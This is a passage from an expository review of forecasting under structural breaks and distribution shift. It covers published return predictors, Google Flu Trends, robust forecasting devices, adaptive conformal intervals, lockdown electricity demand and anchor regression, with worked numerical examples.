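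Holding back data doesn't prevent overfitting if the researcher can test on them repeatedly. If 20 worthless rules are tested with a 5% false alarm rate, one will pass on average. A stricter approach is to wait for new data. Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on the next six months of data.

Overfitting can even look like a market change that makes a trading rule lose money. If a rule's cumulative profits tend to return to a long-run level, the rule that rose furthest above that level by chance will tend to fall back. Whoever picked it for its record will then lose money, even though nothing in the system has changed.

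### Published predictors of share returns

Traders often say that a strategy stopped working because other people found out about it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines how far this is true of academic findings, using 97 company characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns. For each characteristic, McLean and Pontiff simulated buying the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the lowest. The average return was 0.582% a month over the periods used in the original studies.

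They then looked separately at the period between the end of each study's data and its publication, which averaged nearly five years. Data from this period played no part in selecting the predictor, so a return due to chance should vanish as soon as the period begins. But most investors had not yet read the study. Compared with each predictor's own earlier record, returns were 26% lower in this period and 58% lower after publication.

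They treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of chance selection, because some traders will have heard of a finding before it was published. That leaves at least 32 percentage points for the reaction to publication. Trading in the affected shares also rose after publication, and returns held up better where the shares were expensive or risky to trade, which fits this explanation. Returns to such strategies were already falling as trading got cheaper, but a drop of 53% remained after controlling for everything that affected all the predictors in the same month.

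The split is imprecise. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) note that the interval before publication is short enough to leave a standard error of around 10 points, so chance selection could account for anything from nothing to 46% of the original returns. They get a narrower estimate from the strength of the original results. Of 207 published predictors that they re-created, 74 had returns more than four standard errors above zero, which luck alone would produce only about once in 16,000 tries. They estimate that selection explains a decline of about 12%, and a real change in the market another 38 points. The timing of the decline supports this estimate, since returns were about 25% lower after three years, 40% after five and 50% after ten, whereas a decline caused by luck should be complete within months.

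This may not hold for other kinds of financial forecast, such as predictions of whether the whole stock market will do well, which Chen and Zimmermann also consider. When other researchers re-tested 21 predictors that had originally appeared to work in real time, only 10 still pointed in the right direction. Chance seems to have played a much larger part in these forecasts.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give more weight to overfitting. They studied which of 72 strategies' performance fell most after publication. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation, with newer strategies declining more. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a result that depended on a few observations, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy explained almost nothing more. But the year of publication could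 reflect either overfitting or a change in the market, since researchers now search more data and traders react faster.

There is also reason to doubt that publication caused the change. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) searched 29,000 accounting ratios by computer, without using theory, for any that had predicted returns. After the sample ended, the ratios they found kept 51% of their original return, compared with 53% for published predictors. The ratios that were strongest in data from 1963 to 1980 showed no average decline between 1981 and 2004, but after that their returns were 40% of the original level. Overfitting can't easily explain a loss that takes 24 years to appear. A market-wide change, such as the spread of the internet, fits better, although traders may also have learned from published studies of similar ratios.

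Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 predictors in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Because investors everywhere can read the journals, Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading preserved the patterns elsewhere. Overall, chance selection seems to explain less than half of the decline in these predictors, and the evidence that the market changed is stronger than the evidence for why it changed.

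### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes this figure with a delay of one to two weeks, and Google Flu Trends was meant to provide it almost immediately. The project was famous at first for its success and later for its failure. Both overfitting and changes in the system contributed to the failure.

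Google's engineers took the 50 million most common searches from 2003 to 2007 and tested how closely each had followed the CDC's figures. They combined the best 45 into the model, as Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) describe in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They had only 1,152 data points to match, and these held less information than 1,152 independent points would because they came from a few winters. Searches about high school basketball matched well because its season, like flu season, is in winter, and the engineers removed such terms by hand.

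Relying on basketball searches to estimate flu is partly dependence on a regime, although it looks like textbook overfitting and critics have described it that way. The searches would keep matching flu every year as long as flu came in winter, so no number of further ordinary winters would have exposed the dependence. The early record supports this reading, because the estimates kept following the official national figures closely until March 2009.

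Then a new strain of flu arrived in spring. The model picked up only about 3% of the extra doctor visits nationally. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while the model's estimate reached 1.4%. The model accounted for 89% of the weekly variation in New York during the fitting period, but only 3% afterwards.

Google rebuilt the model that September with data from the start of the pandemic, as Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. The new version did much better in the autumn wave. But from 21 August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. In the winter of 2012–13 it put the peak at 10.6% of doctor visits, when the true figure was 6.1%. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it also placed the peak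 three weeks late. Yet Olson and colleagues found that the estimates accounted for 90% of the weekly variation that season. The estimates rose and fell with the real figures but were too high, so anyone who checked only the correlation would have missed the problem.

The model's errors ran in one direction for two years, as they would after a location shift, and several causes are possible. The most common explanation was that alarming news stories made healthy people search for flu. This may have contributed in 2012–13, but the overestimates had started more than a year earlier. The model had also worked during earlier scares, though the bird flu scare of 2005–06 was in the data used to build it. The review *Social media* adds that the model couldn't separate flu from illnesses with similar symptoms.

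Another explanation is that Google changed its search engine. It reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and it reported in February 2012 that it had begun offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "cough". Both changes could increase flu searches without any increase in flu. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is suggestive, but outsiders can't confirm the explanation because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. Olson and colleagues also point to differences between epidemics in their season, their geography and the ages of the people affected.

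A much simpler model, using only the CDC's figures from earlier weeks and the time of year, would have done better. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than Google did. But a model that combined the two sources, and also corrected for Google's recent errors, reduced the average error to 0.232, so the searches evidently contained information about flu that wasn't yet in the official figures. Google recalibrated its model again for the 2013–14 season and stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

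## How quickly can a forecaster recover after a change?

After the mean of a series jumps, a forecaster can remove most of the resulting bias within a few periods, but will make at least one bad forecast first. The methods for doing this, which economists call robust forecasting devices, give the latest data more influence than an ordinary model would, but their forecasts are noisier in calm times. They differ in what they estimate from the latest data and in what can cause them to go wrong.

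### Correcting the old model

The simplest method is intercept correction, which keeps the old model and adds its latest error to the next forecast. In the running example, the old formula is $5 + 0.5\,y_{t-1}$, and after the mean jumps from 10 to 14, its forecasts stay 2 too low on average. Adding the last error raises the next forecast by 2 on average, which removes this bias. Economic forecasters have long made such adjustments by hand and call them add factors.

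Differencing uses the model to forecast the change in the series instead of its level. The forecast becomes

$$\hat{y}_t = y_{t-1} + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - y_{t-2}),$$

which contains neither the old mean nor the new one. For this series, it always gives the same forecast as adding the latest error. A cruder version also drops the 0.5 term and forecasts that the next value will be the same as the last.

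Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and adjusts it by a fixed fraction of each new error. A rolling average is the mean of only the last few values. The table shows how far too low each forecast is on average after the jump, with a smoothing fraction of one half and a rolling average of four values.

| Periods since the jump | Old model | Same as last period | Intercept correction or differencing | Exponential smoothing | Average of last four |
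|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

No method, including the more elaborate ones below, can avoid the first error after a jump, because the data show no sign of the jump until the first outcome arrives. Until then, only information from outside the series can help, as Italian demand did for the French electricity model.

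The methods that recover fastest are also the most sensitive to data errors. Suppose there is no jump, but somebody records one value 4 too high. The old model's next forecast will be 2 too high, the "same as last period" forecast 4 too high, and the intercept-corrected forecast 6 too high. The rolling average will be 1 too high, but for four periods in a row. Intercept correction treats the latest error as permanent, so it works well after a real shift and badly after a recording mistake. Averaging the last few errors makes the correction steadier but slower.

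### Refitting on recent data

A forecaster can also let all the model's parameters change. A rolling window refits the model to only the most recent observations, say the last 40. A forgetting factor keeps all the data but gives an observation from period $t$ a weight proportional to $(1-\lambda)^{T-t}$, where $T$ is the present. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, an observation from 60 periods ago counts for less than 5% as much as the latest one. Both methods estimate the system's average recent behavior, which can be misleading while the recent data still mix two regimes. The forecasts depend heavily on the choice of window length or forgetting factor.

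Pooling avoids that choice by averaging the forecasts of several models, or of one model fitted over many windows. It works best when the forecasts err in different directions. If they all rely on the mean from before the change, their average will too.

The remaining approach is to watch for a change and refit when one appears. A common detector is the CUSUM test, which adds up a model's forecast errors. While the system is stable, positive and negative errors largely cancel, but after a shift they accumulate on one side. In the running example, the sum grows by 2 per period after the jump. If it already contains a hundred errors, chance alone gives it a standard deviation of 10, so an alarm set at two standard deviations would typically take about ten periods to go off. Someone who checks every period needs a higher threshold, because each check adds a chance of a false alarm.

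Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, tested whether monitoring for breaks improves forecasts. When their detector raised an alarm, they assumed that the break had just happened and waited five periods for new data. They then gradually moved weight from a model fitted to all the data to one fitted only to data since the alarm. In one of their simulations, the mean jumped by 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. Compared with a model that ignored breaks, monitoring reduced the typical error over the test period by 9%. A rolling window of 20 observations reduced it by 32%, and pooling forecasts over all possible windows by 21%.

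The gains were smaller on real data from 94 British and 97 American economic series. On the British series from 2000 to mid-2008, monitoring reduced the typical error by about 3% on average and pooling over windows by about 10%. On the American series from 1998 to 2008, the reductions were under 1% and about 5%, and neither method helped between 1975 and 1986. Eklund and colleagues conclude that monitoring adds too little to recommend, although it rarely did much harm. By the time an alarm goes off, the other methods have already been adapting, and a forecaster who waited for it has few new observations to fit a model to. The tests used revised data and ended before the worst of the financial crisis, so they don't show how the methods would have performed during it.

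A forecaster who finds a break can still forecast badly by misjudging what changed. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted monthly British GDP in 2019 and 2020 with a model in which each month's value depends only on the one before. The model described the lockdowns very poorly. They then used an algorithm to search for breaks and outliers, and adding the seven it found made the model fit the past well. But over the next 18 months, the model with these additions forecast far worse than the one without.

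They attribute the simple model's success to unmodelled shifts, which push the estimated persistence towards 1. At a persistence of 1, the model forecasts that the next period will be the same as the last, so it no longer depends on an old mean. The other model's failure has several possible causes, including overfitting and an unlucky starting month. Another possible cause is that the algorithm treated every break as a direct shift in the mean, when the persistence itself may have changed. Castle and colleagues therefore let the persistence change at each detected break as well, which can markedly improve forecasts after a change in persistence.

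### Neural networks that adjust to each window

A neural forecaster typically takes a window of recent values as its input and forecasts the next several values. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to make such a network less dependent on the level of the series. If $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the input window, and $g$ is the network, then the forecast is

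$$\hat{y} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\; g\!\left(\frac{x - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}\right).$$

The full method also includes a small adjustable scaling step. A network that forecasts 10.5 after the values 9, 11, 10 and 11 will forecast 14.5 after 13, 15, 14 and 15, without retraining. So a jump in the mean no longer matters once every value in the window comes from after the jump. According to *NoRIN* (2026), nearly all modern neural forecasters now use this normalisation.

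Reversible instance normalization can fail in much the same way as a rolling average. While the window includes values from both before and after a jump, its mean lies between the old and new levels, and its spread is too large. The method also assumes that future values will have the same mean and spread as the window. Some later versions try to predict how these will change, but *NoRIN* points out that shifting and rescaling can't alter the shape of a distribution. They also can't correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, such as when a Tuesday in lockdown has the demand curve of a Saturday. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* removed the method's components in turn and found several to be redundant or even harmful.

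### Learning during use, and learning too early

A network can also keep training while in use, adjusting its parameters as outcomes arrive. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2022) introduced FSNet, a well-known method of this kind. But the test used for FSNet and several later methods let them learn from outcomes that a real forecaster would not yet have known.

Suppose that at noon on Monday a network forecasts hourly demand for the next 48 hours, up to noon on Wednesday. The test then trains it on all 48 outcomes, moves forward one hour, and has it forecast up to 1 p.m. on Wednesday. The network has already trained on 47 of the 48 values it is now forecasting. In real use, it would have to wait until Wednesday for the full set. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026) states the correct rule: a forecast issued at time $s$ for the next $H$ periods can provide feedback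 at time $t$ only if $s + H \le t$.

*OneNet* (2023) repeated its tests with outcomes withheld until they would have been known in practice, and every method got worse. With a horizon of 48 periods, FSNet fell behind a much simpler network on some datasets. *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which proposes detecting a change before adapting the network, reports the same pattern. In both papers, the proposed method still did best. *Act Now* (2024) reports that when outcomes are withheld in this way, updating a network during use may make its forecasts worse, because too few complete outcomes are available to guide the updates.

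Newer methods try to use whatever information is available before all of a forecast's outcomes are known. By Monday evening, for example, only the first few hours of Monday's forecast have outcomes. *Unmix Drift* (2026) describes methods that update quickly from such partial outcomes and more slowly from complete ones. Another method, PROCEED, compares the current input window with the latest one whose outcomes are fully known, and adjusts the network according to the difference. This lets it react to a change in the inputs before the outcomes arrive, but not to a change that doesn't show up in the inputs.

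### Intervals that widen after a miss

A forecaster's intervals also have to recover. Conformal prediction can put an interval around any model's forecasts. To get a 90% interval, the forecaster collects the sizes of the model's past errors, finds the value that 90% of them fall below, and extends the interval by that amount on either side of the forecast. The coverage is correct on average if past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A regime change breaks this condition. In the running example, a 90% interval around the old model's forecast extends 1.64 in each direction, and after the jump it covers only about 36% of outcomes.

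Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, fix this by widening the interval after each miss and narrowing it slightly after each hit. Let $\alpha$ be the intended share of misses, here 0.1, and let $\alpha_t$ be the share the method currently aims for when it computes the interval. Then

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. Gibbs and Candès set the step size $\gamma$ to 0.005, so a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005.

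| Period after the jump | $\alpha_t$ | Interval extends by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 1.64 | miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 1.67 | miss |
| 3 | 0.0910 | 1.69 | hit |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 1.69 | miss |
| 5 | 0.0870 | 1.71 | |

To cover 90% of outcomes again, the interval would have to extend by 3.28. If the method keeps using error sizes from before the jump, it typically takes about 40 periods to bring $\alpha_t$ down to 0.02, and even then the interval covers only about 63% of outcomes. Adding new errors to the collection speeds up recovery.

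What the method does guarantee is the average over a long time. However the data behave, the share of misses over $T$ periods differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With the settings above, this is 181 divided by $T$, or 18 percentage points over 1,000 periods and less than 2 over 10,000. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so they could all come in the weeks after a shift, when the interval matters most. An interval that included every possible value nine days out of ten and no values on the tenth would also satisfy it.

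Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. Intervals without the adjustment failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals kept close to 90% coverage. But they measured coverage over stretches of 500 trading days (about two years), so a month of poor coverage can go unnoticed.

Later work tries to shorten the delay. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) aims to keep coverage close to the target over any local stretch of time. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the past errors used to build its intervals, but its guarantee, inherited from the original method, still covers only the long run.

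Larger steps also speed up recovery. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study a version that changes the width of the interval directly. If a miss extends the interval by 0.9 and a hit shortens it by 0.1, two misses in the running example take it from 1.64 to 3.44. However, they show that controlling long-run coverage this tightly makes coverage fluctuate even when the system never changes.

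### French electricity demand in the lockdown

The first COVID-19 lockdowns tested many of these methods on the same problem. Obst and colleagues compared the fixed French demand model with several adaptive versions of it. The table shows the models' average errors.

| Method | Before the lockdown | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
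| Fixed model, corrected for recent errors | 1.34% | 4.28% | 2.65% |
| Forgetting factor | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break | | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Fine-tuning | | 2.78% | 1.80% |
| Pool of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Kalman filter multiplies each of the model's effects by a factor that can drift from day to day. After every forecast, it moves the factors in the direction that would have reduced the error. The faster its designers assume the factors drift, the further it moves them. In the version "with a break", Obst and colleagues let the factors move almost freely for one step at the start of the lockdown. Fine-tuning starts from the old model and adjusts all its parameters slightly to fit the newest data as well. After fine-tuning, the model gave the previous day's demand less weight in forecasts for Mondays and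 more in forecasts for Saturdays, because Fridays had become more like weekends.

Adding a break at the lockdown cut the first-month error of a filter that assumed no drift from 4.81% to 2.79%. Without the break, this filter was hardly better than the fixed model, because years of old data outweighed a few weeks of new data. Adding the break amounts to change detection followed by refitting under the best possible conditions, since everyone knew the date. Even the filter with both drift and a break did only a little better than the fixed model in the first two days, with a typical error of 2,674 megawatts compared with 3,005.

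The pool did best in both lockdown periods, partly because it included a crude forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. On its own, the Saturday forecast had an error of 6.09% in the first month, worse than the fixed model. But it was too low while the others were too high, and including it cut the pool's error from 3.01% to 2.54%. From mid-April, when the other methods had adapted, it made the pool slightly worse. By then the pool's error was 1.49%, close to its pre-lockdown level, so recovery had taken about a month.

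### The post-COVID forecasting competition

A live competition in 2021 tested how well forecasters could follow electricity demand once the first shock had passed. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams forecast hourly demand in an undisclosed city 16 to 40 hours ahead, every day for 30 days, and received the latest figures after each submission. The data came from January and February 2021. Of the 37 teams that entered this stage, 20 finished.

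The benchmark repeated the most recent complete day of the same type, and only nine teams clearly beat it. The top five had errors 20% to 30% lower than the benchmark's, while the next four had errors at most 10% lower. All the top teams used data from recent days to update or retrain their models, and three of the top four combined forecasts from many models. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Ziel, 2022) describes one of these three, the third-place entry, which keeps adjusting the weights of the forecasts it combines.

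The winners were two of the researchers behind the French study. Their average error was 10.84 megawatts, or about 1% of the city's average demand. De Vilmarest and Goude (2021), in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, show how much of this accuracy came from adaptation. A linear model they fitted to pre-2020 data had an error of 22.8 megawatts, even with a correction for its errors over the previous day. A Kalman filter cut this to 14.9 megawatts when they chose the speed of drift from pre-2020 data, and to 11.2 when they chose it from 2020 data. So data from a stable period can be a poor basis even for choosing how fast a model should adapt. A method that estimates the speed during use had an error of 11.5 megawatts.

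A single break had worked well in France but was much less reliable here. For filters that otherwise assumed no drift, adding a break in March 2020 slightly improved the linear model but raised a neural network's error from 22.9 to 35.4 megawatts. The teams had to forecast demand for a period more than ten months after the break. By then demand had probably changed more than once, so the data after March 2020 were not a single regime.

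This delay also limits what the competition can show about sudden change. Farrokhabadi and colleagues note that the teams had considerable pandemic data to train on, and that it isn't clear how their methods would perform in a different kind of disruption or in another city.

The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude, kept changing their method by hand during the 30 days, for instance by favouring a model that had recently done well on a particular day of the week. They calculated afterwards that leaving their original combination alone would have reduced their error from 10.84 megawatts to 10.51.

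## What does protection against change cost in calm times?

Castle, Clements and Hendry compare a robust forecasting device to insurance. In calm times, its forecasts are noisier than an ordinary model's, but after a shift they become accurate again sooner. Whether the device is worth using depends mainly on how often the system changes, by how much, and how long the ordinary model would stay wrong after a change.

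### The break-even point

In the running example, as long as the mean stays at 10, the correct model has a mean squared forecast error of 1. The "same as last period" forecast has an error of 1.33, so its protection against change adds an average of 0.33 to the squared error each period.

Now suppose the mean jumps by 2 from time to time, and each time ten periods pass before somebody corrects the old model. During those periods its mean squared error is 5 instead of 1, so each jump adds 10 × 4 = 40 to its total squared error. The crude forecast also misses after a jump, by 2, then 1, then 0.5 and so on, which adds 4 + 1 + 0.25 + … = 5.33 to its total. The difference of 34.67 per jump offsets the crude forecast's extra error of 0.333 per period for 34.67 / 0.333 = 104 periods. If jumps come more often than about once in 104 periods, the crude forecast is more accurate on average.

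The same calculation works for the other devices from the previous section.

| Method | Premium per period | Cost of each jump | Beats the old model if jumps come more often than once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, corrected after ten periods | 0 | 40 | |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.19 | 11.9 | 152 periods |
| Same as last period | 0.33 | 5.3 | 104 periods |
| Average of last four | 0.40 | 18.8 | 53 periods |
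| Intercept correction or differencing | 1.00 | 4.0 | 36 periods |

Intercept correction recovers fastest, but it adds all of the last period's noise to the next forecast. This doubles the error in calm times, which the faster recovery does not justify here. Exponential smoothing recovers more slowly but adds the least error in calm times, and it beats the "same as last period" forecast if jumps happen less than once every 44 periods.

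Protection is less worthwhile when jumps are smaller or the old model is corrected sooner. If the mean jumps by 2 instead of 4, the break-even point for the crude forecast falls from 104 periods to 26. It falls to 20 periods if the jumps are still 4 but somebody corrects the old model after three periods instead of ten. In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle and Clements similarly conclude, for a broader class of models, that robust devices reduce the typical error when the shift is large compared with the noise.

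Forecasters rarely know how often jumps occur. If jumps occur at random, once every 104 periods on average, a record of 104 periods has a 37% chance of containing none.

Eklund and colleagues used simulations to measure how much accuracy protective methods lose when nothing changes and gain when there is a shift. The table shows how much each method changed the typical error over 50 forecasts, compared with a model fitted to all the data. Any shift came after about ten forecasts. Shift sizes are in standard deviations of the noise.

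| Method | No shift | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 20 | +9% | +2% | −42% |
| Rolling window of 60 | +2% | −1% | −21% |
| Pool over all windows | +1% | −2% | −27% |
| Slow forgetting (5% per period) | +4% | −2% | −37% |
| Fast forgetting (10% to 30% per period) | +25% | +16% | −42% |

Fast forgetting and the 20-period window reduce error equally after the largest shift, but fast forgetting increases error much more in calm times. Pooling over windows barely increases error in calm times and still removes about a quarter of the error after a large shift.

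Protection against change also raised errors on economic data. A standard test found breaks in only 6 of the 97 American series. Between 1975 and 1986, fast forgetting raised the typical error on these series by 22% on average, and pooling raised it by 3%. For one series after 1998, fast forgetting made the error almost 16 times as large.

### How much of the past to use

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that a forecaster who knows the mean has shifted can often forecast better by keeping some of the data from before the shift. The old observations bias the estimate towards the old mean, but including them also averages out more of the noise.

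Suppose a series has independent noise of variance 1 and its mean rose by 0.5 ten observations ago. The average of those ten observations estimates the new mean with an expected squared error of 1/10 = 0.100. If the forecaster adds the five observations before the change, a third of the data come from the old regime, and the estimate is too low by 0.5/3 = 0.167 on average. This bias adds 0.167² = 0.028 to the expected squared error, but the variance falls to 1/15 = 0.067, so the total falls from 0.100 to 0.094.

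| Older observations added | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error of the estimated mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.113 |
| 90 | 0.203 | 0.010 | 0.213 |

Adding three older observations works best, but it reduces the mean squared forecast error by only about 1%, from 1.100 to 1.090, because the next outcome has its own noise of variance 1. Adding ninety instead raises the error by about 10%, from 1.100 to 1.213.

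In general, with $v$ observations since a shift of size $\delta$, $k$ older ones and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error of the estimated mean is

$$\left(\frac{k\,\delta}{k+v}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k+v}.$$

With ten new observations, adding a single old one helps only if the shift is smaller than about 1.05 standard deviations of the noise. The jump of 4 in the running example is far too large for that. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that a forecaster should use more old data if the shift is small, if there are few new observations, or if the noise has increased since the shift, which makes the old observations more precise than the new ones. Their proof assumes a single break and inputs that are unrelated to past and future noise.

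It also assumes that the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. In simulations where the forecaster had to estimate both, calculating the best trade-off usually gave slightly worse forecasts than using only the data since the estimated break, because the estimates were too poor. When a small break came after observation 25 of 100, for example, a standard test placed it at observation 16 on average. For small breaks, the most accurate method was to pool forecasts over many windows without dating the break, but for large ones it was better to find the break first. When there was no break, pooling raised the mean squared forecast error by two or three percent, as did choosing the window that would have forecast the latest data best.

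Small shifts are hard to handle even when the forecaster has only two windows to choose from. In an example from *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026), the mean shifts halfway through 500 observations, and the forecaster can use all 500 or only the last 250. The shorter window is better if the shift is larger than 0.09 standard deviations of the noise. But the measured difference between the two halves has a standard error of the same size, so a shift just large enough to matter is hard to distinguish from chance. The paper's method switches to the shorter window only if the two estimates differ by more than a set threshold.

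Better methods can reduce the accuracy lost in calm times. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) tests a way of choosing the window for models that summarise many economic series in a few common factors. In simulations without a change, the method's error was close to that of a model fitted to all the data. With an abrupt or gradual change, it could reduce the typical error by at least 28%.

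Even so, *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window. It also notes that before the financial crisis, some forecasters used windows so short that they contained none of the turbulence of earlier decades. A short window protects against a lasting change but leaves the forecaster less prepared for the return of an old regime, a drawback that calm-time averages don't show.

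### Choosing the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation lets the forecaster choose directly how much protection to buy. It looks for the rule with the smallest worst-case risk over all distributions within a chosen radius $\rho$ of the observed one, $\hat{P}$, as measured by some distance $D$:

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q:\, D(Q,\hat{P}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

The set of distributions within the radius is called a ball. If the radius is zero, this is ordinary fitting.

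A simpler set shows what happens as the radius grows. In the running example, consider all forecasts of the form $10 + b\,(y_{t-1} - 10)$. With $b = 0.5$ this is the old model, and with $b = 1$ it is "same as last period". If the mean moves by $d$ and the series has settled there, the mean squared forecast error is

$$1 + \tfrac{4}{3}\,(b - 0.5)^2 + (1-b)^2 d^2.$$

The second term is the premium, and the third is the damage from the shift. Suppose the forecaster chooses the $b$ that minimizes the worst case over all shifts up to a given size.

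| Largest shift in the set | Best $b$ | Error with no shift | Error after the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.31 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

So the crude rule is the extreme case of a worst-case method, for someone who thinks the mean could go anywhere. The first steps from the old model towards the crude rule add little error in calm times. A plain average of the two forecasts, which has $b = 0.75$, raises the error in calm times by only 0.08 and cuts the error after a jump of 4 from 5 to 2.08.

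Protection against one kind of change can increase the damage from another. Suppose the forecaster guards against errors in recording the last value instead of shifts in the mean. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, point out that the best defence against input errors with variance up to $\gamma$ is to add a penalty of $\gamma b^2$ when fitting. This is ridge regression, which modellers also use against overfitting. The penalty makes $b$ smaller, so the forecast depends less on the last value. With $\gamma$ equal to the variance of the series, $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. After a jump of 4 in the mean, the mean squared forecast error would be about 10, twice that of the old model.

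If the set is too large, the forecasts become useless. An example in the section on the meaning of robustness used constant forecasts for a town whose demand averages 100 megawatts. If the set included every mean from 0 to 1,000 megawatts, the constant forecast with the smallest worst case would be 500. It would be wrong by about 400 megawatts every day, to protect against changes that nobody has reason to expect. Similarly, if the inputs could contain errors of any size, $b$ falls to zero and the forecaster ignores the data.

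### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose anchor regression, which builds the set from changes that have already happened. It needs an anchor, a variable that changed the system from outside during the fitting period, such as the location, the year or a policy.

Suppose a chain of shops wants to predict sales $Y$ from advertising $X$. Head office sometimes raises advertising by one unit and sometimes lowers it by one unit, and this decision is the anchor $A$. Shop managers also advertise more when local demand $H$ is high, but the forecaster can't observe $H$. The equations are those of an example in the paper:

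$$X = A + H + \text{noise}, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}.$$

Each extra unit of advertising raises sales by 1. But ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives a coefficient of 1.67, because high advertising is also a sign of high demand. The higher coefficient improves the forecasts as long as managers set most of the advertising. If head office changes advertising in every shop by several units, high advertising no longer means high demand, and the forecasts go wrong.

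Instrumental variables regression avoids this by using only the changes in advertising that head office caused, and so recovers the true coefficient of 1. Its error stays the same however far head office moves advertising, but it doesn't use advertising as a clue to demand.

Anchor regression lies between the two. It splits each forecast error $r = Y - bX$ into the part that the anchor predicts, $r_A$, and the rest, and chooses $b$ to minimise

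$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - r_A)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_A^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary least squares, and as $\gamma$ grows the result approaches instrumental variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the worst-case squared error over shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times as strong as those the anchor caused in the fitting data. In the example, $\gamma = 5$ covers shifts of up to 2.24 units and gives a coefficient of 1.29.

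| Shift in advertising | Least squares | Anchor regression, $\gamma = 5$ | Instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| 1 (as in the fitting data) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 4.35 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5.00 |

For shifts of the usual size, anchor regression has 12% more error than least squares, and instrumental variables 36% more. Least squares is the most accurate of the three for shifts up to about 1.5 units, anchor regression from there to about 3.5, and instrumental variables beyond that. Forecasting with the true causal effect therefore increases error under the usual shifts to protect against very large ones, which may never come.

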